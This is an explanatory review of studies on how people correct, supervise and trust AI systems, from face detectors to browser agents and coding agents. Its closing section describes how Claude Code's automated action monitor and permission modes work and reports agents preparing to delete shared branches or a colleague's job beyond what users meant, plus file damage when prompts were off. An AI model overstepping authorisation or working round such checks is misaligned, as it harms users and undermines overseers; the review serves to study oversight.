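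In human teams, people tend to trust a decision-maker more when they have had a say. In *Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams*, Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza (1995) proposed that team members find a procedure fairer when the leader considers their input and when it influences the decision, and that this sense of fairness makes them more committed to the decision and more attached to the group. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) report in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* that members did place more trust in a leader who actively considered their input. They add that trust fell when the decision-maker ignored people's input, and cite a 1996 experiment by Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke with similar results.

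Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to react to software in the same way, trusting a system more if their corrections seemed to improve it and less if their corrections achieved nothing. They also knew that forecasters were more willing to use an algorithm whose answers they could adjust.

### A face detector that people could correct

In one experiment, 153 online workers reviewed photographs in three rounds of 30. They believed that an AI system had drawn a box around each human face, but the researchers had drawn the boxes by hand. The researchers included mistakes in 18 of the 90 images, either leaving a face unmarked or putting a box around something else. The simulated system's accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the last for some participants, while for others it stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%.

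About half the participants corrected the system's mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them that the system would use these corrections to update itself after each round, and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did so. The other participants only judged whether the system had got each image right, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

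People who corrected the system trusted it less and rated it less accurate. The difference between groups accounted for roughly 4.9% of the variation in trust ratings and 3.5% of the variation in accuracy ratings (generalised eta squared of 0.049 and 0.035). The trust effect corresponds to a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations.

The gap did not depend on whether accuracy rose or fell, although participants noticed these changes. Those who saw the system improve were more likely than those who saw no change to believe that it had used their corrections correctly, but their trust was not clearly higher. Participants may have judged the system on the whole session, in which everyone saw the same number of errors.

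This is a limited test of the theory from human teams. Drawing a box around a missed face is more like doing a chore than giving an opinion, and the system did not openly reject anyone's input. Even the people who could not correct anything expected the researchers to read their answers. The trust questionnaire was also rather narrow, covering whether the system was reliable, whether its outputs were as good as a highly competent person's, and whether it was easy to follow. The researchers did not measure whether people would rely on the system less.

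The design also could not show why trust fell. Only the people who corrected the boxes thought the system was learning from them, so they might have lost trust because its progress disappointed them rather than because they were correcting its mistakes.

### Separating the correction from the belief that the system is learning

Six years later, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reported three more experiments by the same researchers. The first used the face detector again, this time with 107 people and a constant accuracy of 80%. Some participants only judged the images, while others also redrew the boxes. Within each group, some believed the system would update after each round, and the rest believed their answers were for quality control.

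Believing that the system was learning made no clear difference to any of the ratings. The comparison may have been weak, though, because participants who were told that the system would update agreed only slightly that it used their feedback correctly, with an average of 4.7 on a seven-point scale.

In this experiment, redrawing the boxes made no statistically significant difference to trust, and the difference in rated accuracy fell just short of significance (the paper gives a *p*-value of 0.050, but its test statistic implies about 0.06). The paper's abstract nevertheless says that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer. The groups differed clearly only when asked to look back over the session. People who had redrawn boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed (effect size 0.037). In the 2020 experiment,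 correcting the system had made no clear difference to answers to that question.

Both experiments found that corrections can make people think worse of a system, but on different measures. The experiments are not independent, because the researchers reused their 2020 data for two of the four groups. The missing effect on trust could be due to chance. If the groups were about equal in size, an experiment with 107 people would detect a loss of trust as large as the one in 2020 only about 60% of the time.

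Participants in all four groups thought the system became less accurate between the first round and the last, although it made the same number of mistakes in each.

### From faces to textbook passages

Honeycutt and colleagues wondered whether the face task had turned people against the system because whether a face is in the box is a matter of fact, not opinion. In much of the research that found benefits from user control, by contrast, people were adjusting a system to suit their own preferences.

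The second and third experiments in the 2026 paper therefore used a program that classified passages from computer science and history textbooks, much like the one described earlier. The researchers built a real classifier and altered it so that the words "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted towards history instead of computer science. It was right 80% of the time. Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages, each shown with the program's answer and the five words that had contributed most to it.

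One group checked the program's output for quality control. A second group corrected its answers and rated how relevant the five words were. A third group did all this and could also replace and reorder the words. The second and third groups believed the program would learn from them, but again it did not. Each passage had a correct topic, while the best five words were partly a matter of opinion.

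The second experiment had 144 online workers. The third repeated it with 94 people from a university computer science department and varied the order of the passages. The kind of feedback made no clear difference in either experiment to trust, rated accuracy or how relevant people found the program's words.

| Experiment | People | Effect of giving more feedback on trust | Effect on rated accuracy | Rated accuracy over the session |
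|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Lower (0.049) | Lower (0.035) | Varied with the real accuracy |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | No clear difference | Lower, but just short of significance | Fell (0.022) |
| Passages, online workers | 144 | No clear difference (0.012) | No clear difference | Rose (0.166) |
| Passages, computer science department | 94 | No clear difference (0.029) | No clear difference | Rose (0.045) |

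The trust effect sizes for the two passage experiments come from the paper's test statistics. The effect in the computer science department is more than half the size of the 2020 effect, but it covers differences among three groups, so it may not reflect lower trust among people who gave more feedback. With groups this small, the experiment with online workers had roughly a 60% chance of detecting a drop in trust as large as the one in 2020, and the experiment in the computer science department had about a 40% chance. It is therefore too early to conclude that people can correct a text classifier without losing trust in it.

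The change in perception over the session is better established. People thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better, although neither changed. The perceived improvement in the text classifier was much smaller in the experiment that varied the order of the passages. The original order may therefore have contributed to it, but the participants also differed between the experiments.

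Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people who saw the program's reasoning gradually came to accept it. If so, the rise came from seeing the reasoning rather than from giving feedback on it, because it also occurred among people who were only checking for quality control. A list of plausible words may then persuade users that a program is improving even though it still misclassifies one passage in five.

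### Why correcting a system might lower trust in it

Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) suggested that correcting errors makes them more memorable. Fixing a wrong box takes more time and attention than agreeing with a correct one, so the mistakes may stand out more when people rate the system. This would explain why it made no difference whether people thought the system was learning.

Some independent evidence suggests that the errors people see while teaching a system affect how much they trust it later. Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (2020), in *In Automation We Trust*, had 605 people train a simulated dog-breed classifier. Participants saw 25 photographs with the system's labels, which they could keep or change. After a pause in which the system supposedly updated itself, they checked its labels on 25 more photographs.

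The researchers varied which photographs people saw during training. In active learning, a common technique, users give feedback on the examples on which the system has the lowest confidence, because it can learn the most from them. One group therefore saw only low-confidence photographs. A second group saw only high-confidence photographs, and the other three groups saw a mixture. The final check used the same mix of photographs for everyone.

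| Photographs seen during training | Trust at the end (1 to 7) | Labels changed in the final check |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence only | 4.87 | 11% |
| Mixed, from high to low | 4.55 | 17% |
| Mixed, in random order | 4.50 | 17% |
| Mixed, from low to high | 4.46 | 18% |
| Low confidence only | 3.98 | 22% |

The system was wrong more often when its confidence was low, so people in the last group had seen more mistakes. Because everyone could change labels, the experiment shows the effect of encountering errors, not of correcting them. It suggests that a real system using active learning could lose its users' trust by asking for help only with its hardest cases.

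However, lower trust was not necessarily worse. The system's average confidence was between 71% and 82%, depending on the breeds, and its labels were right about that often, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of the labels in the final check were wrong. People who had trained it on low-confidence photographs changed about that many. Those who had seen only high-confidence photographs changed about half as many, so they must have missed a lot of errors. Iuzzolino and colleagues did not score the changes as right or wrong, so the less trusting group may also have changed some correct labels.

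Another possibility is that people resent the effort. Honeycutt and colleagues noted in 2020 that participants may have found correcting the boxes inconvenient. The 45-second waits could also have annoyed them, but the 2026 face experiment makes this less likely. In that experiment, the participants who were told that the system was learning also had the waits, and this had no clear effect.

The text experiments are evidence against the idea that effort alone caused the loss of trust. Choosing and ordering five words is probably at least as much work as redrawing a box, yet people who could do this for all 45 passages did not clearly trust the program less than the others. Effort may have more effect on whether people use their control than on their trust. Honeycutt and colleagues cite several studies in which giving people more control increased their mental effort and made them less inclined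 to use that control.

Honeycutt and colleagues favour a distinction between objective and subjective feedback. Correcting a plainly wrong answer feels like repairing a faulty product, whereas changing an answer that is partly a matter of opinion feels more like personalising the product, which is a benefit of using it. They cite a study in which users who could adjust how a recommendation system weighted its sources found the same recommendations more relevant.

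This is plausible, but the text experiments only partly fit it. The people who corrected the program's topics were also repairing plain mistakes, since no passage was ambiguous. If repair lowers trust, they should have trusted the program less than the people who were only checking for quality control did, but there was no clear sign of that. The loss of trust may have been too small to detect, because changing a topic takes much less work than redrawing a box.

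The two tasks also differ in how much of the users' work involved errors. In the face task, a correct image needed no changes and people had to redraw a wrong one, so nearly all their extra work was correcting the system's mistakes. In the text task, people could choose better words for any passage, including those the program had classified correctly. If errors lower trust because people remember them, whether users give feedback only after errors may matter more than whether the feedback is objective.

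An experiment could separate these explanations by having some people adjust every box to fit the face more tightly, whether or not the system had found the right place. If obvious errors themselves reduce trust, trust should fall as before. If corrections reduce trust by drawing attention to errors, spreading the adjustments across all the images should make it fall less.

Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity within a single task. They also note that the text task gave people an explanation of each answer, whereas the box around a face is part of the answer. Either difference could account for the results. Feedback in their experiments was compulsory, while most products let users decide when to give it. Voluntary corrections would take less effort overall, but users would probably still put most of it into mistakes they noticed.

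### When the system really changes

None of these systems learned anything. The researchers had good reason to deceive participants about this. In some earlier studies, people's feedback did improve the system, which made it impossible to tell whether they liked having control or just liked a better system. But someone who corrects a real program over several weeks can see whether the same mistakes come back. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which users became frustrated when they could not see what their feedback had changed, partly because they expected larger and faster changes than the system could deliver.

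In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) used a system whose behaviour did change. They asked 280 people to correct a software agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants watched the agent play and pointed out the moves they would have made differently. From several versions of the agent that the researchers had trained in advance, the system then picked the one that best matched all of that person's corrections so far. Each participant did this five times.

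The corrections did not always help. In the group that received every update automatically, the new version did better on the board the participant had just corrected in 74% of cases, but better on average across 18 different boards in only 65%. The other participants could reject an update after watching the old and new versions play side by side on the board they had just corrected, a random board, or a board where the two versions' scores differed most.

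When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who watched the board they had just corrected chose the better version 42% of the time, compared with 73% for those who watched the board with the largest difference. The researchers had warned everyone that updates could make the agent worse.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the poor result to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps. That may be part of the explanation, but people who watched the corrected board could also have been misled by a real improvement there. An update that responds to someone's corrections on one board may well improve play on that board and worsen it on others. The user would then see the agent stop making the mistake she had pointed out and have no way of knowing about the new ones.

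Being able to reject updates seems to have improved the results. The final agents scored 8.11 on average in the group that received every update automatically, 9.02 in the group that saw a random board, and 9.77 in the group that saw the board with the largest difference. The gap between the first group and the other two may come partly from the ability to reject updates and partly from what people saw before they decided.

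At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a cash bonus, which measures reliance more directly than a questionnaire. People who had seen the boards with the largest differences chose the agent most often, though the difference was statistically clear only compared with those who had seen random boards. The largest-differences group was also the only one in which people who chose the agent had better agents than people who played themselves, as we would expect if their trust was well calibrated.

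On average, participants in every group rated the agent as less skilled than themselves. These ratings may have been accurate, because the researchers designed the task so that people could easily spot the agent's bad moves. Since everyone corrected the agent, the experiment cannot show whether doing so lowered their trust in it.

People who watched the board they had just corrected agreed more strongly that the demonstrations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 out of 7, compared with 4.55 for those who saw the board with the largest differences). However, they were worse at noticing when their feedback had done harm. Solomon and colleagues suggest showing users both boards, the corrected one to confirm that the system has responded and the other to show what else has changed.

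## Users who edit an AI assistant's plan and supervise its steps

An AI assistant that acts on a user's behalf may spend her money before she can correct a mistake. Many assistants therefore write a plan first, so that the user can correct it before they act. She may also supervise the steps as the assistant carries them out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of involvement with everyday tasks such as setting alarms and booking flights.

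### One task from plan to transaction

In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The assistant wrote a numbered plan. Step 1 was to log in to the bank account. Step 2 was to exchange the currency, with separate substeps for buying the euros and selling the dollars.

The assistant took exactly one action for each main step of this sensible-looking plan. Step 2 required two actions, so the assistant bought the euros but never sold the dollars. To prevent this, the user had to split step 2 so that the sale became a new step 3.

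| Stage | What the user could do |
|---|---|
| Before the assistant starts | Edit the text of a step, add a step, delete a step, or split a step in two |
| When the assistant proposes an action | Proceed, give feedback in words and get a new proposal, or specify the action by choosing it from a list and filling in the details |
| After the action | Go on to the next step, or give feedback and have the assistant try again |

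Users could not change the plan once the assistant had started, so anyone who noticed only then that the sale was missing from it could no longer add it.

### What involvement did to the results

He and colleagues assigned 248 online participants to four groups of about 60. The groups differed in whether participants could edit the plan or had to accept it, and in whether they directed the execution or it ran automatically. Everyone did the same six tasks in a simulation, so no real money moved, but participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

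The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a plan covered everything the task required. The table shows the plan ratings and the share of correct results.

| Task | Plan rating, original | Plan rating, after editing | Correct: fully automatic | Correct: user directs execution | Correct: user edits plan | Correct: user does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
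| Pay off a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing improved the faulty currency plan, though only about one participant in nine ended up with both transactions. On average, editing made all three good plans worse. The clearest harm was in the alarm task, where accuracy fell from 95% to 75% among people who edited the plan and then let the assistant run.

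Directing the execution clearly helped only with the trip to Japan, where the plan was fine but the assistant then chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Most people who could reject the itinerary still got a wrong result, but 22% to 23% of them got the right one, compared with 3% to 6% of those who could not reject it. He and colleagues consider involvement in execution more consistently beneficial than involvement in planning. Average accuracy fits that view, but across all six tasks directing the execution raised it by only about 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

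Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could direct the execution, 114 intervened at least once. They usually intervened by specifying the action themselves (445 times) instead of giving feedback (254 times). The most common change to a plan was deleting a step, which people did 394 times, while they split steps 126 times. These deletions may explain how good plans got worse. Some participants found the plans far too detailed, but the assistant needed the details to fill in its actions.

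The experiment provides little evidence on whether involvement matters more when the stakes are higher. He and colleagues chose three tasks that people in a small pilot study had rated as risky (the currency, credit card and repair tasks) and three they had rated as less risky. But all the risky tasks came with faulty plans and all the others with good ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of risk from those of plan quality.

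### Trust in plans and trust in results

Participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome and, later, whether they trusted the execution. He and colleagues scored each answer for calibration:

*C*(plan) = *I*(trust = yes and rating = 5) + *I*(trust = no and rating < 5)

*C*(result) = *I*(trust = yes and result correct) + *I*(trust = no and result wrong)

*I* is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a user scores 1 for trusting a good plan or distrusting a faulty one.

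The average score for plans was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group. Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored 0.50, because half of the original plans were good. Most participants seem to have trusted nearly every plan, since they scored between 0.75 and 0.97 on the three good plans but between 0.03 and 0.27 on the three faulty ones. Being able to edit the plans did not improve the scores overall, and it lowered them in the alarm task.

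People judged results somewhat better than plans. In the fully automatic group, participants scored 0.66, while trusting every result would have scored 0.54. The difference was clearest in the currency task, where only 11% of that group distrusted the plan but 48% distrusted the execution. The execution was wrong every time, but by then participants could do nothing about it. One participant suggested alternating between planning and testing, and He and colleagues similarly propose that the assistant do a trial run so that the user can see the outcome before deciding whether to step in.

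The score for plans has a weakness, because the researchers asked about the outcome but marked the answer against the plan's rating. The credit card plan was rated 3, so trusting it counted as a mistake, yet the automatic assistant got that task right 78% of the time. Trusting the trip plan counted as correct, although the automatic assistant almost always got that task wrong. The score for results avoids this problem, and involvement made no clear difference to that score either.

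Involvement also did not change participants' general trust in the assistant, as measured by a questionnaire at the end. Editing plans made the work more mentally demanding, more rushed and more frustrating, while directing the execution took more effort. People were also less confident about whichever stage they had been involved in. The fully automatic group was the most confident, even though the assistant failed at almost half of its tasks, so the other groups' lower confidence may have been more accurate.

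### Which findings should hold for stronger assistants

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model far weaker than current ones. Even when a plan was rated 5, the result was wrong about a third of the time, nearly always because the assistant filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. Current agents make far fewer of these errors. They can also usually take as many actions as a step requires, so the missing sale of dollars is weak evidence about them.

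It is harder to say whether editing would still damage good plans. As with other corrections, the same editing habits would do more net harm if the plans were better. But a stronger model might recover better from a clumsy edit, for instance by working out a detail the user had deleted.

Misplaced trust in faulty plans seems more likely to persist. He and colleagues attribute this trust to how plausible the plans looked, and one participant explained, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Stronger models write plans that look at least as good. The calibration score could also hide the problem, because if 95% of an assistant's plans are good, a user who trusts all of them scores 0.95 without detecting any bad ones.

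Reading a plan will probably remain tiring, since the effort depends more on the plan's length than on the model's ability. As errors become rarer, the user gains less from that effort. However, even a perfect planner lacks information its user hasn't given it, such as whether she would rather pay more than take a night flight, and getting that information may become the main reason to involve her.

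### Planning together with newer assistants

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental Microsoft agent that browses the web and runs code. If a request is unclear, the agent first asks a question. It then shows its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the plan directly or by sending a message, and the agent starts only when she accepts it.

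The designers give four reasons why editing the plan might be worth the user's time. It can clear up an ambiguous request before the agent spends an hour on the wrong task. The user can also contribute what she already knows, such as which website officially sells the charger for her laptop. She may be better than the agent at planning in some fields. Finally, if she knows the plan, she may not have to watch the agent so closely. The first two reasons should still apply to stronger agents, but the third will matter less as agents get better at planning.

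A later study of the same agent casts doubt on the fourth reason. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company run three tasks at once. They could edit the plans, take over the browser and approve important actions. Even so, 16 of the 31 attempts that ran to completion gave a wrong result. The task that went wrong most often, in ten of twelve attempts, was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

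In follow-up studies, also with 12 people each, participants judged answers that the agent had already produced. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying that the agent's approach was reasonable. Participants found fewer errors with a flowchart of the agent's process than with either of two other designs. A later display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations) but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people using this display missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the ordinary display. These small studies suggest that a sensible-looking process can mislead users of newer agents too.

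Better editing tools may not solve the problem. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people at an industrial research lab a series of plans, some with errors, drawn as diagrams of connected steps. With a basic version of the tools, participants could change steps by hand or ask the assistant to rewrite the whole plan. With a richer version, they could also ask it to rewrite a selected part, or to merge or split steps. They produced slightly better plans with the basic version, although the richer tools saved them some effort.

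Ten of the 13 participants preferred to review the plan thoroughly before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to change. Participants came to trust the automatic merging and splitting more as they used it, but they also got tired and checked less. Late in a session, some accepted plausible results that they would have examined earlier. Sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, so someone who edits one plan a day may not tire in this way.

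Participants regarded having the assistant rewrite the whole plan as a gamble, but a separate test without users suggests that rewriting only part of it can be riskier. On maths problems, plans that a language model had rewritten in full led to the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 55% when the model saw and rewrote only the selected part. Some of the gap may come from the instructions, which named the steps to change for full rewrites but not for partial ones. Still, a user who limits a change to one step may not realise that other steps depend on it.

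### When the assistant asks first

Answering a clarifying question takes a user less work than editing a plan, but agents ask few such questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested models with simulated users who sometimes left requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Across all tasks and models, only 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said.

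Good questions can also have a drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. All participants then got one answer that met every stated requirement and two that each violated one requirement.

In the smart-lock task, for example, the user needed a lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether she wanted to install it herself. If she did, it recommended a lock she could install, but in the faulty version that lock would take two weeks to arrive, missing the deadline she had given at the start.

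| Average result | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions made people more willing to accept both correct and faulty answers, without making them better at telling the two apart. People accepted correct answers more often than faulty ones by 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty answer when the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned another topic.

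General trust in the assistant did not clearly differ between the groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in reliance. However, most people who had answered questions said that being asked made them trust the answer more.

Some of the extra acceptance was justified. People who had answered questions got recommendations that matched their preferences, while the others got options chosen at random. Those who had answered questions asked for fewer changes based on taste (in 11% of cases, compared with 19%). They had also already thought about two of the topics, which could explain some of the time saved. Zheng and colleagues planted the same number of mistakes for both groups, but if questions led a real assistant to make fewer mistakes, checking less might be reasonable. The researchers suggest that the assistant should most carefully check the parts it has asked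 about, since users are likely to check those parts least.

### Supervising a browser agent on manipulative pages

A good plan can also go wrong because of what the agent encounters while carrying it out. "Dark patterns" are designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Each of their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight. They supervised it by watching recordings, which they could pause, allow to continue, or skip if they disagreed with its actions.

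People were less likely to fall for the manipulation under supervision in ten of the 16 tasks and more likely in two. In the other four, everyone avoided it with or without supervision. The researchers report a lower likelihood under supervision in 14 tasks, but that count includes these four.

Some of the benefit may also have come from the agent, because the comparison is between people working alone and people supervising an agent. In an earlier test without supervisors, Operator avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. The table shows those five, plus two that Operator handled by itself.

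| Manipulation | Operator without a supervisor | People alone avoided it | People supervising avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the shopping cart | Avoided it | 70% | 100% |
| Choice that leads somewhere unexpected | Avoided it | 70% | 92% |
| Harmful option selected in advance | Asked the user | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent question | Asked the user | 45% | 82% |
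| Forced communication or disclosure | Asked the user | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | Asked the user | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | Asked the user | 40% | 25% |

The supervised runs did worst in exactly the five tasks where Operator had asked for a decision. In three of these, at least half of the supervisors fell for the manipulation. Each figure is based on only about 11 people, so the drop for registration could easily be chance. But the pattern suggests that asking the user to make a difficult choice does not ensure that she sees the problem.

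Participants often avoided manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Stopping the agent this way is cautious, but it leaves the task unfinished.

Tang and colleagues identify three drawbacks of supervision. People's attention narrowed to what the agent was doing, and they reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. They also had more to keep track of, because the agent's written plan and its browser appeared side by side and changed quickly. Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Finally, they felt less in control, especially when the agent picked one of several suitable products without asking. Many were happy for it to fill in forms but wanted to choose what to buy themselves.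 Participants were watching recordings and could not take over the browser, which probably added to this feeling.

### Checking an answer and changing it

People in the browser experiment mostly watched and judged, while those in the planning experiments could also change what the assistant did. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), a survey of 153 chatbot users, suggests that these two kinds of involvement relate differently to trust. Most respondents were students in technical fields, and two-thirds used a chatbot every day.

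| Agreed that they... | Share | Correlation with trust | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-check information before acting on it | 67% | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Often ask the chatbot to improve an answer | 75% | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Feel comfortable telling it when it is wrong | 74% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Prefer to approve automatic actions | 67% | 0.19 | 0.39 |

People who trusted the chatbot more were about as likely to check its answers as people who trusted it less. One respondent said they usually trusted the answers but always checked them. Pyae concludes that checking is a routine, like proofreading, and that more trust would not necessarily make people stop. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people checked less even though their trust did not clearly rise.

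People who changed answers tended to be more satisfied and perhaps slightly more trusting, though the links with trust disappeared in a second statistical test. In the face-detection experiments, by contrast, correcting the system made people think worse of it. But a survey cannot show whether changing answers makes people satisfied or whether satisfied people put more work into the conversation.

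The difference between checking and changing may also be partly due to the wording of the statements. The statement about double-checking describes a habit, whereas feeling comfortable with correcting a chatbot and preferring to approve its actions are attitudes. It is also uncertain whether trust and checking are unrelated. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation moved from 0.01 to −0.12, which is consistent with either no relationship or a modest negative one.

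Respondents rated their satisfaction at 4.2 out of 5 on average but their control over the chatbot at 3.3. Pyae suspects that they felt less in control because their corrections had no lasting effect. Several wanted the chatbot to remember corrections, while others worried about what it might learn from users who were wrong.

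## Developers who approve a coding agent's actions one by one

Most of the chatbot users in Pyae's survey preferred to approve automatic actions. Programmers who use coding agents have a lot of experience with this. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Claude Code, a coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every file change and every command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Much of the evidence on how people respond to such requests comes from Anthropic, which benefits when people let Claude Code run for longer.

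### What an approval prompt shows

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a date that a web shop displays in the wrong format. The agent can read the project's files without asking, but it needs her approval to change one of them, install a missing package, run the tests and upload the result to the team's shared copy of the project, so she has to answer four prompts. She can approve or refuse each action and attach a comment for the agent. Some prompts also include an option to stop asking about similar actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, this option appears only when the prompt can show her everything she would be allowing.

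Approval prompts differ in how much they show. A request to edit a file may include a preview of the change, but a request to run a command often shows only a one-line command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 review, finds that these one-line prompts are the most common kind and the least informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. Of the 290 reports of file damage it analyses, 31 involved an uninformative prompt and 80 involved users who had turned prompts off. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often prompts prevent damage.

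Developers who don't want to answer every prompt have several alternatives. They can write standing allow-rules, for example that the agent may always run the project's tests. They can put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area from which it cannot reach the rest of the computer, although this takes effort to set up. They can turn off the prompts altogether, or have a second AI model check the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six settings:

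| Mode | What Claude Code may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the project, and a few other harmless actions |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands, such as copying or moving |
| Plan | Read files and run commands that the automated check approves, while preparing a plan |
| Auto | Everything, unless the automated check blocks it |
| Don't ask | Read files and use tools approved in advance; it refuses anything else |
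| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no check |

A few actions, such as deleting certain critical folders, normally require the user's approval even in the last mode.

### Replacing the user with an automated check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes how the check works. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check, since developers can review and undo such edits. Most other actions go to a second language model, which sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into approving something. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders the flagged actions. If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back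 to asking the user.

The check is supposed to judge both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

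Developers originally had to turn auto mode on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that it would be the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August. By early December it was the default on all plans for people using a recent version in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Many developers who want to approve actions themselves now have to choose that setting, but most of the usage data below comes from a time when manual approval was the default.

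### How experienced users supervise the agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

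Anthropic explains the two trends by saying that experienced users stop approving actions in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. But the trends are separate averages, so they do not show that the same users who turned on automatic approval also interrupted more.

These comparisons are observational. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, while many who disliked it probably gave up earlier. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users had to approve actions until they changed the default setting.

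More interruptions also don't necessarily mean that people catch more dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Similarly, when Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they intervened, in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, and only 34% that it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A user watching the agent can often correct a misunderstanding after a minute or two, but the agent may finish a deletion before she has read the command.

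Wu and colleagues also asked developers how much autonomy they gave the agent in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities explained only 2%. Developers seem to have a personal level of autonomy, like the control-room operators who settled on one preferred level of automation, although neither factor explained the other 70% of the variation.

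Developers who gave the agent more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

In the August article, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of action prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. It sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. But it acknowledges that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

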